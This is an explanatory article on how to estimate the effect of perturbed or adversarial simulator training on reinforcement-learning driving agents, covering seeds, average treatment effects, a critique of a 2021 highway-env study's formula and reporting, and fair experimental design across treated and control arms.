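# Estimating the effect of perturbed training on reinforcement-learning agents' performance in risky scenarios

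## What perturbed training is and what its effect means

Perturbed training means training a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator that designers have made noisier, more hostile or more collision-prone than the ordinary one. The designers hope the agent will later cope better with danger. To check, they train other agents in the ordinary simulator, run both groups through test scenarios, and subtract one group's average score from the other's. The difference estimates what statisticians call a treatment effect. An agent that received perturbed training is a *treated agent*, one trained in the ordinary simulator is a *control agent*, and all the agents trained under one condition make up an *arm*.

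### A car on a highway

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In modern work a neural network usually computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward.

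The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes a simple example from a driving simulator called highway-env. The agent controls one car on a straight four-lane road with 50 other vehicles, and once a second it chooses an action such as changing lane, speeding up or slowing down. Each drive, called an episode, ends when the car crashes or 40 seconds have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and a good policy has a high expected return.

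The Farama Foundation's source code for the simulator sets the rewards. The car earns up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and loses 1 for a collision. The code then rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1 because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, an agent that could receive negative rewards might learn to crash early to cut a bad episode short. After rescaling, a car at top speed in the rightmost lane earns one point a second, or 40 for a full episode. A car driving at 20 metres per second in the leftmost lane earns two thirds of a point a second, or about 27 for a full episode. A crash lowers the agent's total mostly because the agent misses the rewards for the rest of the episode.

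### Why training twice gives two agents

A training run is one complete training of one agent from a fresh random start. Researchers then freeze the agent, so that it stops learning, and run it through test episodes. Both stages use random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which is why Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calls machine-learning systems "deterministically random".

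The training seed fixes the network's initial weights, the random actions the agent tries while exploring, and the traffic it meets. The test seed fixes the random draws of a test episode, such as where the other cars start. In practice, "the seed" is often several numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Env* page, which documents a widely used programming interface for such environments, describes one seed for the environment's random number generator and another for sampling random actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets separate seeds for Python and two of its libraries, and warns that runs on graphics processors may still not match bit for bit. The remaining differences can come from low-level floating-point arithmetic, which *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats as a source of variation separate from the seed.

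Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect of the training seed using a simulated drone learning to hover. They trained five agents with the same seed and five with different seeds, kept everything else the same, and tested every agent on the same 20 episodes. The five agents that shared a seed had identical network parameters, and each scored 18.43. The five with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The exact match took some engineering, because in a conventional setup, where agent and simulator exchange messages asynchronously, the drone's path varied from trial to trial even though every trial began in the same state.

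A different seed matters this much because the differences compound. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies two sources of variation, the agents' different starting weights and the different streams of data they then see. The starting weights affect the data because an agent generates its own training data by acting, and its actions depend on what it has learned so far. Patterson and colleagues compare a single agent to one rat in a maze, and a fully specified algorithm (the learning rule with all its settings) to the rat's subspecies. As with the rat, testing one agent provides little evidence about the algorithm.

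The spread can also be lopsided. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the return of each available action, on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Most agents finished with a return near −450 and some with one near −250, so the average, about −425, is typical of hardly any of them. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two popular algorithms 100 times each on 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 percent of the runs with the algorithm PPO failed. So if a researcher trains one agent in a perturbed simulator and one in the ordinary simulator, and the first drives better, the difference may be due entirely to luck.

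### Why disturb the simulator at all

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03 percent of real driving time, or about one second per hour. An agent that trains in realistic traffic therefore spends nearly all of its time in safe situations. The same paper cites a test in which driving models' collision rates rose up to 26-fold over the standard evaluation when they faced artificially generated hazards, such as cut-ins and sudden lane changes.

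*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why more ordinary driving is a poor remedy. A learning algorithm improves a network by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, from a batch of sampled experience. Suppose critical events make up a share $10^{-r}$ of the samples, and the uneventful samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The uneventful samples still add noise. Liu and Feng compare an estimate from the whole batch with one that sets every uneventful sample's contribution to zero. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the whole-batch estimate is at least $10^r$ times as large. If critical events made up 0.03 percent of the samples, that factor would exceed 3,300.

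The theorem also assumes, roughly, that gradients are as large in uneventful moments as in critical ones. Liu and Feng expect this to hold best at the start of training, when the weights are random, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact factor. As a car's driving improves, it has fewer critical events to learn from.

One of their remedies is more data on rare events, whether collected or generated. Perturbed training generates such data, but the theorem only partly supports it. Unlike discarding uninformative samples, filling the road with reckless drivers changes the average gradient, because the agent now maximises its return in traffic that differs from ordinary traffic. It may get better at avoiding crashes but worse at everyday driving, or it may improve at neither. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses an adversary that changes the paths of nearby vehicles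 to lower the agent's return. It warns that, without limits on the adversary, the agent can lose any useful learning signal and end up driving too timidly.

Training can also be perturbed in different ways. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, has shown its simulator generating tornadoes and a reckless driver leaving the road. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) proposes an adversary that attacks only at the few moments that matter, on the grounds that attacks at harmless moments weaken the training. Neither the theory nor the variety of methods establishes whether a given disturbance helps a given agent, so the effect has to be measured.

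### Potential outcomes

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out the usual definition of a treatment's effect, building on work by Donald Rubin. A unit is anything that can receive the treatment. Here it is a training run, identified by its training seed before training starts. Each unit has two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the score its agent would get after perturbed training, and $Y(0)$ is the score its agent would get after ordinary training. The effect on that unit is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. An effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of perturbed training" is undefined until we specify what the control agents do instead.

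Normally nobody can see both numbers. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and illustrates it with a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and cannot also spend that year on the old one. (Software loosens the restriction, since an experimenter can start the same seed again in the other simulator.) The statistical way around the problem is to give up on single units and ask for the average treatment effect, or ATE:

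$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

*Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge* (Rana and Malhi, 2021) uses this expression for highway-env agents trained among risky drivers. The right-hand side makes it useful because one group of units can supply the first average and a different group the second.

For example, suppose there are only four training seeds, and the score is the number of test episodes, out of 100, that the agent finishes without a collision.

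| Training seed | Y(1), perturbed training | Y(0), ordinary training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| C | 85 | 35 | +50 |
| D | 65 | 70 | −5 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | +15 |

A researcher who can do only four training runs puts two seeds in each arm and sees four of the eight scores. If A and B go to the treated arm, the averages are 75 and 52.5, and the estimate is 22.5. If C and D go there, it is 7.5. There are six ways to split the seeds, and the six estimates average exactly 15. Any single estimate may be too high or too low, but random assignment makes these errors average to zero, because which arm a seed joins has nothing to do with how well it would have done.

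Without that independence, the subtraction can mislead however many runs there are, because the average over the units that got the treatment may not equal the average that all units would show under it. Holland calls the naive difference only a "prima facie" effect. For training runs, researchers can ensure independence by drawing the seeds for both arms from the same source and keeping every run. Suppose instead that a researcher has many runs like these four and discards the control runs that collapse, as C does. The control average rises from 60 to about 68, and the estimated effect shrinks by more than half.

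The table also shows that the average effect is a poor guide to any single case. Perturbed training makes seeds B and D slightly worse, and most of the average gain comes from C, a run that would otherwise have failed. This pattern is plausible, since runs often fail outright in the experiments of Tanaka and Mahmood.

### The quantity to estimate

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, urge evaluators to write down their estimand, the exact quantity that they set out to estimate, because a benchmark score by itself leaves open what it is an estimate of. For a comparison of two training regimes, Sharma defines the estimand as an average over seeds of the difference in outcomes, with a single seed governing everything from the first weights to the final evaluation. For agents that train first and take their tests afterwards, it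 helps to keep the two seeds apart:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{s,e}\big[\,Y(1,s,e) - Y(0,s,e)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the training seed, $e$ is the test seed, and $Y(1,s,e)$ is the outcome when an agent trained from seed $s$ with perturbed training drives test episode $e$. $Y(0,s,e)$ is the corresponding outcome with ordinary training. The expectation is over both seeds, so $\tau$ describes the training method rather than any particular agent.

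Not everyone needs that quantity. A company about to install one finished agent in its cars may care only about that agent, and would then hold $s$ fixed and average over test episodes alone. The two quantities require different experiments, because ten thousand test episodes with one treated and one control agent can precisely estimate the difference between those two agents but provide almost no information about $\tau$.

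Using the formula also involves several choices that don't appear in it, including the training algorithm (with its network, settings and length of training) and the perturbation. Tanaka and Mahmood found that runs of SAC varied less than runs of PPO. If perturbed training helps mainly by preventing failed runs, it will help less with an algorithm that seldom fails. As perturbations, denser traffic and a calculating adversary are different treatments, even if both papers have "robust training" in their titles.

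The mix of test scenarios can determine whether perturbed training appears to reduce or increase crashes. Suppose it prevents ten crashes in every 100 hazardous episodes but causes two extra in every 100 ordinary ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, it would reduce crashes by four per 100 episodes. If only 0.03 percent of episodes were hazardous, it would increase crashes by about two per 100.

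The last choice is which outcome to measure. Return is an imperfect measure of safety. Under highway-env's default rewards, a car that drives fast in the right-hand lane and crashes in its thirtieth second has already earned 29 points, while a slow car that stays in the left lane for the full 40 seconds without crashing ends with 27.

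## A complete example: the 2021 highway driving study

Rana and Malhi presented their study of highway-env agents at a conference in Beijing in October 2021. They trained one set of agents among reckless simulated drivers and another among ordinary ones, tested both sets in both kinds of traffic, and reported the difference in reward as an average treatment effect. Few studies of perturbed training set out the causal calculation so explicitly, which makes this one easy to follow and check. However, the printed formula contains an error, and the results leave out several numbers a reader would need.

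### Five driving tasks

Highway-env contains several small driving environments besides the four-lane highway. Rana and Malhi used five of them and increased the traffic step by step in each.

| Task | Other vehicles, from lightest to heaviest traffic | Further changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes on a highway | 50 to 150 | Density up by 100 percent, 20-second episodes |
| Making a U-turn | 3 to 12, in steps of 3 | |
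| Driving on a two-way road | 5 to 15 in the agent's direction, 2 to 6 oncoming | Road shortened to two thirds of its length |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 to 30, in steps of 5 | New vehicles appear with rising probability |
| Driving through a roundabout | 5 to 15 | |

The researchers trained separate agents for each traffic count and tested each one at the count used in its training. At a given count, the treated and control simulators differed only in how recklessly the other cars drove. An effect measured at 150 vehicles is therefore the effect of training with more reckless drivers on an equally crowded highway. It doesn't show whether training in heavy traffic helps an agent that later drives on emptier roads, or whether training in light traffic helps on crowded ones.

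The vehicle count can also be a misleading measure of crowding. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* defines a function, create_random, that places each new car a short distance ahead of the front-most car. With the default settings for a four-lane highway, this distance averages about 21 metres, so 50 cars stretch over roughly a kilometre, with the agent's car behind them. Even at the simulator's top speed of 40 metres per second, the agent covers only 800 metres in 20 seconds, so raising the count from 50 to 150 would only add cars too far ahead for it to reach. The density setting controls how closely the cars are packed. If the 2021 version worked the same way, any trend in the lane-changing results comes almost entirely from the increase in density rather than the vehicle count.

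### Making the other drivers dangerous

According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, a standard car in highway-env changes lane only if it gains something and the car behind it in the new lane won't have to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. The cars are nearly identical, since their only random trait is an exponent, drawn between 3.5 and 4.5, that controls how quickly a car eases off the accelerator as it approaches its target speed.

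How politely the other cars drive affects what an agent can learn. The Farama Foundation deliberately left safe following distances out of the reward, reasoning that an agent should benefit from keeping its distance anyway because the car in front might brake at any moment. But if the car in front never does anything surprising, an agent loses nothing by tailgating. Reckless drivers make tailgating risky, which is probably the best argument for expecting the treatment to work.

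Rana and Malhi made the other drivers less predictable with a pair of formulas:

$$\text{acc}_p = \text{acc}_{\min} + \text{rand}[0,1]\,(\text{acc}_{\max} - \text{acc}_{\min})$$

$$\text{str}_p = \text{str}_{\min} + \text{rand}[0,1]\,(\text{str}_{\max} - \text{str}_{\min})$$

The term rand[0,1] is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A draw of 0 gives the lower limit for acceleration (acc) or steering (str), a draw of 1 gives the upper limit, and a draw of 0.5 gives the midpoint. Moving the limits apart makes extreme values more common. If both limits move outward by the same amount, the average stays the same and only the spread increases.

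The formulas probably describe a random draw that sets the weights of each car's driving rule. If they chose its acceleration at each moment instead, the traffic would jerk about at random. The Farama Foundation includes a type of car whose random traits follow exactly this pattern, and there the draw sets the weights. One weight governs braking when the gap ahead is too short. Its usual value is 2, so a car that is one metre too close brakes at 2 metres per second squared, other things equal. The default limits are half and one and a half times the usual value, so this braking ranges from 1 to 3 metres per second squared. If a designer widened the limits to 0.2 and 3.8, some cars would hardly react to a short gap, and others would brake almost twice as hard as normal. Each car would drive consistently, but the agent could no longer assume that they all drive alike.

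Anyone repeating the study needs to know which reading is correct, because random jerking and consistently bad driving are different treatments. Rana and Malhi name create_random as the function they changed. In the Farama Foundation's current code, that function only places a car on the road and gives it a speed, so we can't tell from it which limits they used or how far they widened them.

### Training the agents

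Both arms used DQN, which learns to predict the return of each available action, with a dueling network. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design because in many situations the choice of action hardly matters. On an empty road, for example, a car can move left or right with much the same result, but it still helps the agent to know whether its situation is good or bad. The network therefore splits into two streams. One estimates the value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$, and the other estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ there compared with acting as usual. Wang and colleagues illustrated the split with the Atari racing game Enduro by measuring how strongly each part of the screen influenced each stream. The value stream responded to the road and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage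 stream responded mainly when a car was immediately ahead and the agent had to choose which way to go.

The network then has to combine the two streams into a prediction $Q(s,a)$ for each action. Rana and Malhi print the plain sum:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Wang and colleagues considered this formula and rejected it. Adding 5 to $V$ and subtracting 5 from every $A$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so training on the predictions can't determine what either stream should contain. They report that the plain sum performs poorly in practice, and in all their experiments they subtracted the average advantage first:

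$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. Rana and Malhi based their agents on an existing open-source library, so their code may well have included the correction, and the printed equation may just be shorthand. If they did use the plain sum, it impaired learning equally in both arms. The comparison would still be fair, but the effect might differ with a network that learns better.

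The remaining settings were the same for both arms. Three shared layers of 256, 192 and 128 units fed the two streams, and each stream had two layers of 128 units. The learning rate was 0.0005 and the batch size was 100. The discount factor, which shrinks the weight of later rewards, was 0.99, so a reward 19 steps away counted for about 83 percent of an immediate one. Training lasted 3,072 episodes, but a crash ends an episode early, so the two arms may have done different amounts of driving.

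### The formula and its error

After training, Rana and Malhi tested both agents on a risky test set and a regular test set, with 100 samples of each. They varied the random seed between samples so that an odd arrangement of cars would not skew the results. This produced four average rewards for each task and traffic count, one for each combination of agent and test set.

Their formula combines the four averages into one number. The original tells the two test sets apart only by the upper limits of its sums, $N_T$ and $N_C$, which both equal 100. With $N$ for that common number, $T$ for treated, $C$ for control, and the test sets spelled out, it reads:

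$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{T}_{\text{risky},i} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{T}_{\text{regular},i} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{C}_{\text{risky},i} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{C}_{\text{regular},i}\right]$$

The last sign should be a minus. As printed, the formula subtracts the control agent's reward in risky traffic and then adds its reward in regular traffic. Invented averages show the consequence.

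| | Risky test set | Regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| Treated agent | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Control agent | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Difference | +0.10 | +0.02 |

As written, the formula gives 0.60 + 0.80 − 0.50 + 0.78 = 1.68, which is far too large for an effect, since no reward in the table is above 0.80. With the sign corrected, it gives 0.60 + 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.78 = 0.12.

The literal version of the formula would also show a benefit where none exists. If the treated agent were an exact copy of the control agent, with averages of 0.50 and 0.78, the result would be 1.56. The better the control agent drives in regular traffic, the larger the supposed effect of the treatment. If rewards are positive and the control agent does better in regular traffic than in risky traffic, the result cannot be negative, however badly the treated agent drives.

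This is very likely a typing error, such as missing brackets around the two control terms. Rana and Malhi describe the first two terms as the treated agent's reward in both environments and the last two as the control agent's, and they say the effect is the difference between the two. Their code probably doesn't contain the same error, but a reader can't rule it out without the four underlying averages.

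The corrected formula still needs a different divisor. The brackets hold 200 treated samples and 200 control samples, and dividing by 100 gives the sum of two effects, +0.10 and +0.02 in the example. To get their average, 0.06, the formula has to divide by $2N$:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{T}_{\text{risky},i} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{T}_{\text{regular},i} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{C}_{\text{risky},i} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{C}_{\text{regular},i}\right]$$

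Dividing by $N$ is less serious than the wrong sign, because it doubles every effect and can't make harm look like benefit. But it makes the number hard to interpret, since a reader who sees 0.12 will naturally take it as the average gain per test sample, which is 0.06.

Even the correct average can hide worse performance in regular traffic. Suppose the treated agent had scored 0.75 in risky traffic and 0.65 in regular traffic. The separate effects would be +0.25 and −0.13, and the average would again be 0.06, even though this agent drives much worse than the control agent in regular traffic and the original treated agent drives slightly better. The formula also gives the two test sets equal weight. If almost all real driving is uneventful, an average weighted to match would be close to 0.02 for the original agent and −0.13 for the hypothetical one. Reporting the two effects separately would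 have taken only one more number per comparison.

### What they found

Rana and Malhi report that perturbed training helped in all five tasks, and that the treated agents beat the control agents at every level of traffic. As traffic increased, average reward fell in both groups, but the treated agents' relative advantage grew. Rana and Malhi attribute the fall in reward to shorter gaps between vehicles, more collisions and slower progress.

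The consistency of the results is some evidence that perturbed training helps. The U-turn and intersection tasks alone involve nine traffic counts. If perturbed training made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all nine would favour the treated agents is 1/512. This calculation assumes that the nine comparisons are independent, which requires new training runs with different seeds at every count. If the same seed were reused, one lucky seed could explain all nine results, and the evidence would be much weaker.

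It is unclear how many training runs Rana and Malhi did. They write that they trained "unique agents" for each traffic count, which might mean one treated and one control agent per count or several of each. If they trained one of each, luck in training could account for the difference at any single count. They also give no confidence intervals, so readers can't judge whether the effect really differs from one traffic count to the next.

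The 2021 highway driving study reports the effects as plots of percentages, without a table of the underlying rewards, and does not specify what they are percentages of. In the invented example, the same four numbers can give three different percentages. The control agent's average over both test sets is 0.64. Dividing the average effect by 0.64 gives a gain of about 9 percent, while dividing the sum of the two effects by 0.64 gives 19 percent. The gain on the risky test set alone is 20 percent.

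The missing base also makes it hard to interpret the growth of the effect with traffic. Suppose the treated agent's advantage is 0.06 at every level of traffic, while the control agent's average reward falls from 0.64 in light traffic to 0.40 in heavy traffic. As a percentage of the control agent's reward, the advantage rises from 9 percent to 15 percent. Rana and Malhi did see average rewards fall as traffic increased, so some or all of the reported growth could come from dividing by a smaller reward. The absolute differences would show whether the advantage itself grew.

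### Reward is not a count of collisions

Rana and Malhi conclude that the treated agents are "better collision deterrents", but the outcome they measured was average reward. The Farama Foundation's simulator rewards speed and penalizes collisions in most of its tasks, including the highway task. An agent can raise its average by crashing less or by driving faster, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. Under the highway task's current default rewards, a car that speeds up from 22 to 25 metres per second without changing lane gains 0.08 points a second. That is more than the average effect of 0.06 in the invented example, and it requires no improvement in safety. A treated agent could even crash slightly more often and make up the lost reward by driving faster.

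"Average reward" is ambiguous, because it can mean reward per episode or reward per second. For example, in a 20-second episode under the same default rewards, one car drives at 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane and crashes in the tenth second. Another stays in the left-hand lane at 20 metres per second and never crashes. The slow car earns more per episode (13.3 points against about 9.3), but the fast car earns more per second (0.93 against 0.67). A crash barely lowers the average per second, because it also removes the rest of the episode from the denominator.

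Collisions would have been easy to count, because the Farama Foundation's highway task checks at every step whether the agent's car has crashed. A collision rate for each arm and each test set would have supported or contradicted the claim about safety. The reported rewards make the claim plausible, particularly if the treated agents did learn to leave longer gaps, but they can't confirm it.

Rana and Malhi acknowledge other limits. They covered only a few driving scenarios, used one kind of agent, and let only one car learn. They also concede that their random drivers don't necessarily behave like people. The study's motivation was that real drivers are sometimes tired or inexperienced, but a uniform draw is a crude model of either because it makes extreme drivers as common as average ones. If acceleration and steering are drawn separately, as they are in the simulator's own routine, bad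 braking and bad steering are also unrelated, whereas a tired driver may well do both badly.

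## Building the treated and control agents

Before training the agents, researchers need to describe the perturbation precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. Rana and Malhi did not do this in their highway study. Researchers then have to keep everything else the same in both arms, which is harder than it may seem.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust-training methods with a shared set of tests, describes each disturbance with seven entries: the part of the simulation that changes, the quantity within it, how new values are chosen, the size of the change, how often the simulator draws a new value, any schedule over time, and the random seed. In the highway study, the entry for how often values are drawn would have shown whether each reckless car got a new value at every step or kept one for the whole episode.

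### Kinds of perturbation

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change: the starting state, the agent's observations, how the simulator carries out the agent's actions, the reward, and the transition dynamics (the rules that produce the next state). Packing the cars more tightly changes the starting state, and making other drivers reckless changes the transition dynamics even if the physics stays the same.

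| What changes | Example | Natural unit of dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users' behaviour | Some cars barely react to a short gap | Range of the drivers' braking weights |
| Traffic density | Cars start closer together | Cars per kilometre |
| Physics | A slippery road | Ratio to the normal friction |
| Observations | Noisy sensor readings | Noise relative to each reading's usual spread |
| The agent's own actions | The brakes respond late | Milliseconds of delay |
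| An adaptive adversary | A second agent learns when to push a robot | Largest force allowed |

Designers can also corrupt the reward. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a module alters both the state and the reward before they reach the agent. A frozen agent no longer uses rewards, so corrupting them during a test doesn't affect its behavior. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupt the reward only during training and test the resulting agents under ordinary conditions.

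Unlike the other kinds of disturbance, the adversary also learns, and it receives more reward when the agent does badly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the disturbances are often more plausible if the adversary can change only a few physical parameters, instead of intervening freely at every step. Because the adversary adapts as the agent improves, the treatment is a procedure for generating disturbances rather than a fixed set of them.

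Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and in their own small experiments, that the ranking of training methods changed depending on which component they disturbed. For example, an agent that copes well with noisy sensors may do no better than other agents among reckless drivers.

### Measuring the dose

One way to define a dose is as a distance between the ordinary simulator and the altered one. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, studied groups of agents, such as taxis sharing a grid of streets, and put a limit on how far the environment could change:

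$$\delta(M, M') \le K$$

Here $M$ is the original environment, $M'$ is the altered one, $\delta$ is the distance between them, and $K$ is the largest distance allowed. The simplest distance is the smallest number of elementary changes needed to turn $M$ into $M'$. An elementary change alters the starting state, the reward for one action in one state, or the transition probabilities for one action in one state. A new wall that stops a taxi driving from one square to the next counts as one change. Changing a passenger's destination counts as two, because the old destination now brings a penalty and the new one a reward.

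Counting is easy but can mislead. As Keren and colleagues point out, a single change from a positive to a negative reward can transform an agent's behaviour. In their experiments they use a distance that also reflects the size of each change. For a state $s$ in the original environment and its counterpart $s'$ in the altered one, it is

$$d(s,s') = \max_{a}\Big\{\,|r(s,a) - r'(s',a)| + c\,T\big(P(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\,P'(\cdot\,|\,s',a)\big)\Big\}$$

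The first term is the difference in reward for action $a$. In the second, $T$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of $T$. Suppose rewards are unchanged, but the car ahead brakes sharply in 1 percent of steps in the ordinary simulator and 5 percent in the altered one. Then a probability of 0.04 has to move from "drives on" to "brakes sharply", and if those outcomes are 10 units apart, $T$ is 0.4. The distance between the environments is the sum of the distances over all states.

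A realistic driving simulator has too many states to enumerate, so most researchers measure disturbances in physical units instead. Chen and colleagues define four levels of disturbance for each quantity. For gravity in their walking and hopping tasks, the levels range from 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest to 0.6 or 1.4 times normal at the most severe.

Even when measured in physical units, different kinds of disturbance aren't comparable. In one test, a model controlled a two-armed robot using camera images. Strong blur changed the images by only 13 percent but cut the model's performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

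Even when the unit and limit of the dose are fixed, an agent's performance depends on which disturbance is chosen. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured the dose in the cooking game Overcooked as the number of changes to the starting kitchen, such as an onion or a dish left on an empty counter, and allowed at most three. On one kitchen layout, agents without robust training scored 342 in the ordinary kitchen, 88 when the changes were random, and 37 when an attack algorithm chose them.

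It would therefore help to report both the dose in physical units and the drop in score when an ordinarily trained agent enters the perturbed simulator. The drop measures how hard the disturbance is for an agent that has never trained with it.

### Equal experience

Giving both arms the same number of training episodes, as in the highway study, doesn't guarantee equal practice. Suppose control agents drive for 40 steps on average before a crash ends the episode, and treated agents, surrounded by reckless drivers, for only 25. After 3,000 episodes each:

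$$3{,}000 \times 40 = 120{,}000 \text{ steps} \qquad\qquad 3{,}000 \times 25 = 75{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

The treated agent has had 37.5 percent less practice. It has probably also had fewer network updates, because a learner such as DQN usually updates its network every fixed number of steps. It would need 4,800 episodes to catch up, but calculating that number from an average episode length isn't reliable, because episodes get longer as the agent learns to avoid crashes. It is simpler to stop training both agents after the same number of simulator steps. The treated agent will then have more episodes and probably more crashes, but that is part of what the treatment is supposed to provide.

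In this example, equal episodes put the treated arm at a disadvantage, so a gain would be more impressive than it looks. The bias reverses in tasks where success ends the episode. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode and another that happens to reach the goal after 100. By the second episode, the first agent seems to learn much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Similarly, if a perturbation makes an intersection harder to cross, treated agents may spend longer on each attempt and get more practice.

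In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on a greater variety of highway scenarios helps. They kept the total number of simulation steps constant, so agents with more scenarios spent less time on each, and extra practice couldn't explain any improvement. The share of scenarios that agents passed soon levelled off as variety increased, but measures of safety kept improving.

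Many comparisons give one group more training than the other. Chen and colleagues trained most agents based on PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for 2 million steps. They used about 5 million steps for ATLA, which trains a PPO agent against an adversary that corrupts its observations. They explain that these are the official ATLA settings and that the original ATLA research made the same unequal comparison. Even so, the difference in scores combines the effects of the adversary and the extra steps.

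For a walking humanoid robot, the same researchers gave each method 147 million steps. This time they counted the adversary's training toward that total, so PPO had 1,500 rounds of learning, while the ATLA agent and its adversary had 750 each. Equal totals are the right choice for someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of simulation. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the perturbation on learning should instead give the agents equal numbers of steps and report the adversary's additional steps separately.

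### Equal tuning and selection

Both arms also need the same learning algorithm. One family of methods in Chen and colleagues' library learns from a fixed set of recorded data and adds futures generated by a model. These methods scored 9.8 points higher than the average of six standard algorithms, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Most of this apparent gain came from starting with a good algorithm, IQL. All three methods in the family build on it, and they scored only 2.5 points higher than IQL alone, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 4.9.

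Treated and control agents can have different settings even when they use the same algorithm. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Chen and colleagues trained the standard algorithm SAC with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.99, but used 0.001 and 0.95 for the version trained with randomised physics. Any difference in performance on this task could therefore come from the randomised physics, the settings, or both.

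Using the same settings for both arms is simplest, but settings tuned in the ordinary simulator may suit the control agents better. The alternative is to tune each arm separately, with the same number of attempts for each. Suppose that perturbed training has no effect, and that average scores under different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 50 settings will be about 9.0 points above the average, and the best of 5 only about 4.7. A researcher who tries 50 settings for perturbed training and 5 for the control will therefore find a gain of about 4.3 points that comes only from the unequal tuning.

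Choosing which saved version of an agent to test raises the same problem. An agent's performance goes up and down during training, so testing its best version gives it an advantage over an agent tested at the end of training. Chen and colleagues test the final version of every agent except those trained with RFQI, a method that has its own rule for keeping the best version. Researchers who select a version should use the same rule and validation scenarios for the treated and control agents, and keep those scenarios out of the final test.

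The stopping rule can also give treated and control agents different amounts of training. Under a rule such as "train until the average return reaches 30", slow learners train for longer, and treated agents may well learn more slowly because their simulator is harder.

### Separating bundled treatments

Suppose the treated simulator has both denser traffic and more erratic drivers. Comparing agents trained in it with agents trained in the ordinary simulator gives the combined effect of both changes, which may be all that a manufacturer needs. To find out which change caused the effect, a researcher can train agents under all four combinations of traffic density and driver behavior, in a two-by-two design. The invented scores below are the number of collision-free episodes out of 100 on a risky test set.

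| | Calm drivers | Erratic drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal density | 60 | 66 |
| High density | 62 | 78 |

Let $Y_{de}$ be the average score, where $d$ is 1 for high density and $e$ is 1 for erratic drivers. The main effect of each change is its average effect over the two levels of the other:

$$\text{Density} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 12) = 7$$

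$$\text{Erratic driving} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 16) = 11$$

The interaction is the amount by which one change alters the effect of the other:

$$\text{Interaction} = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) = 12 - 2 = 10$$

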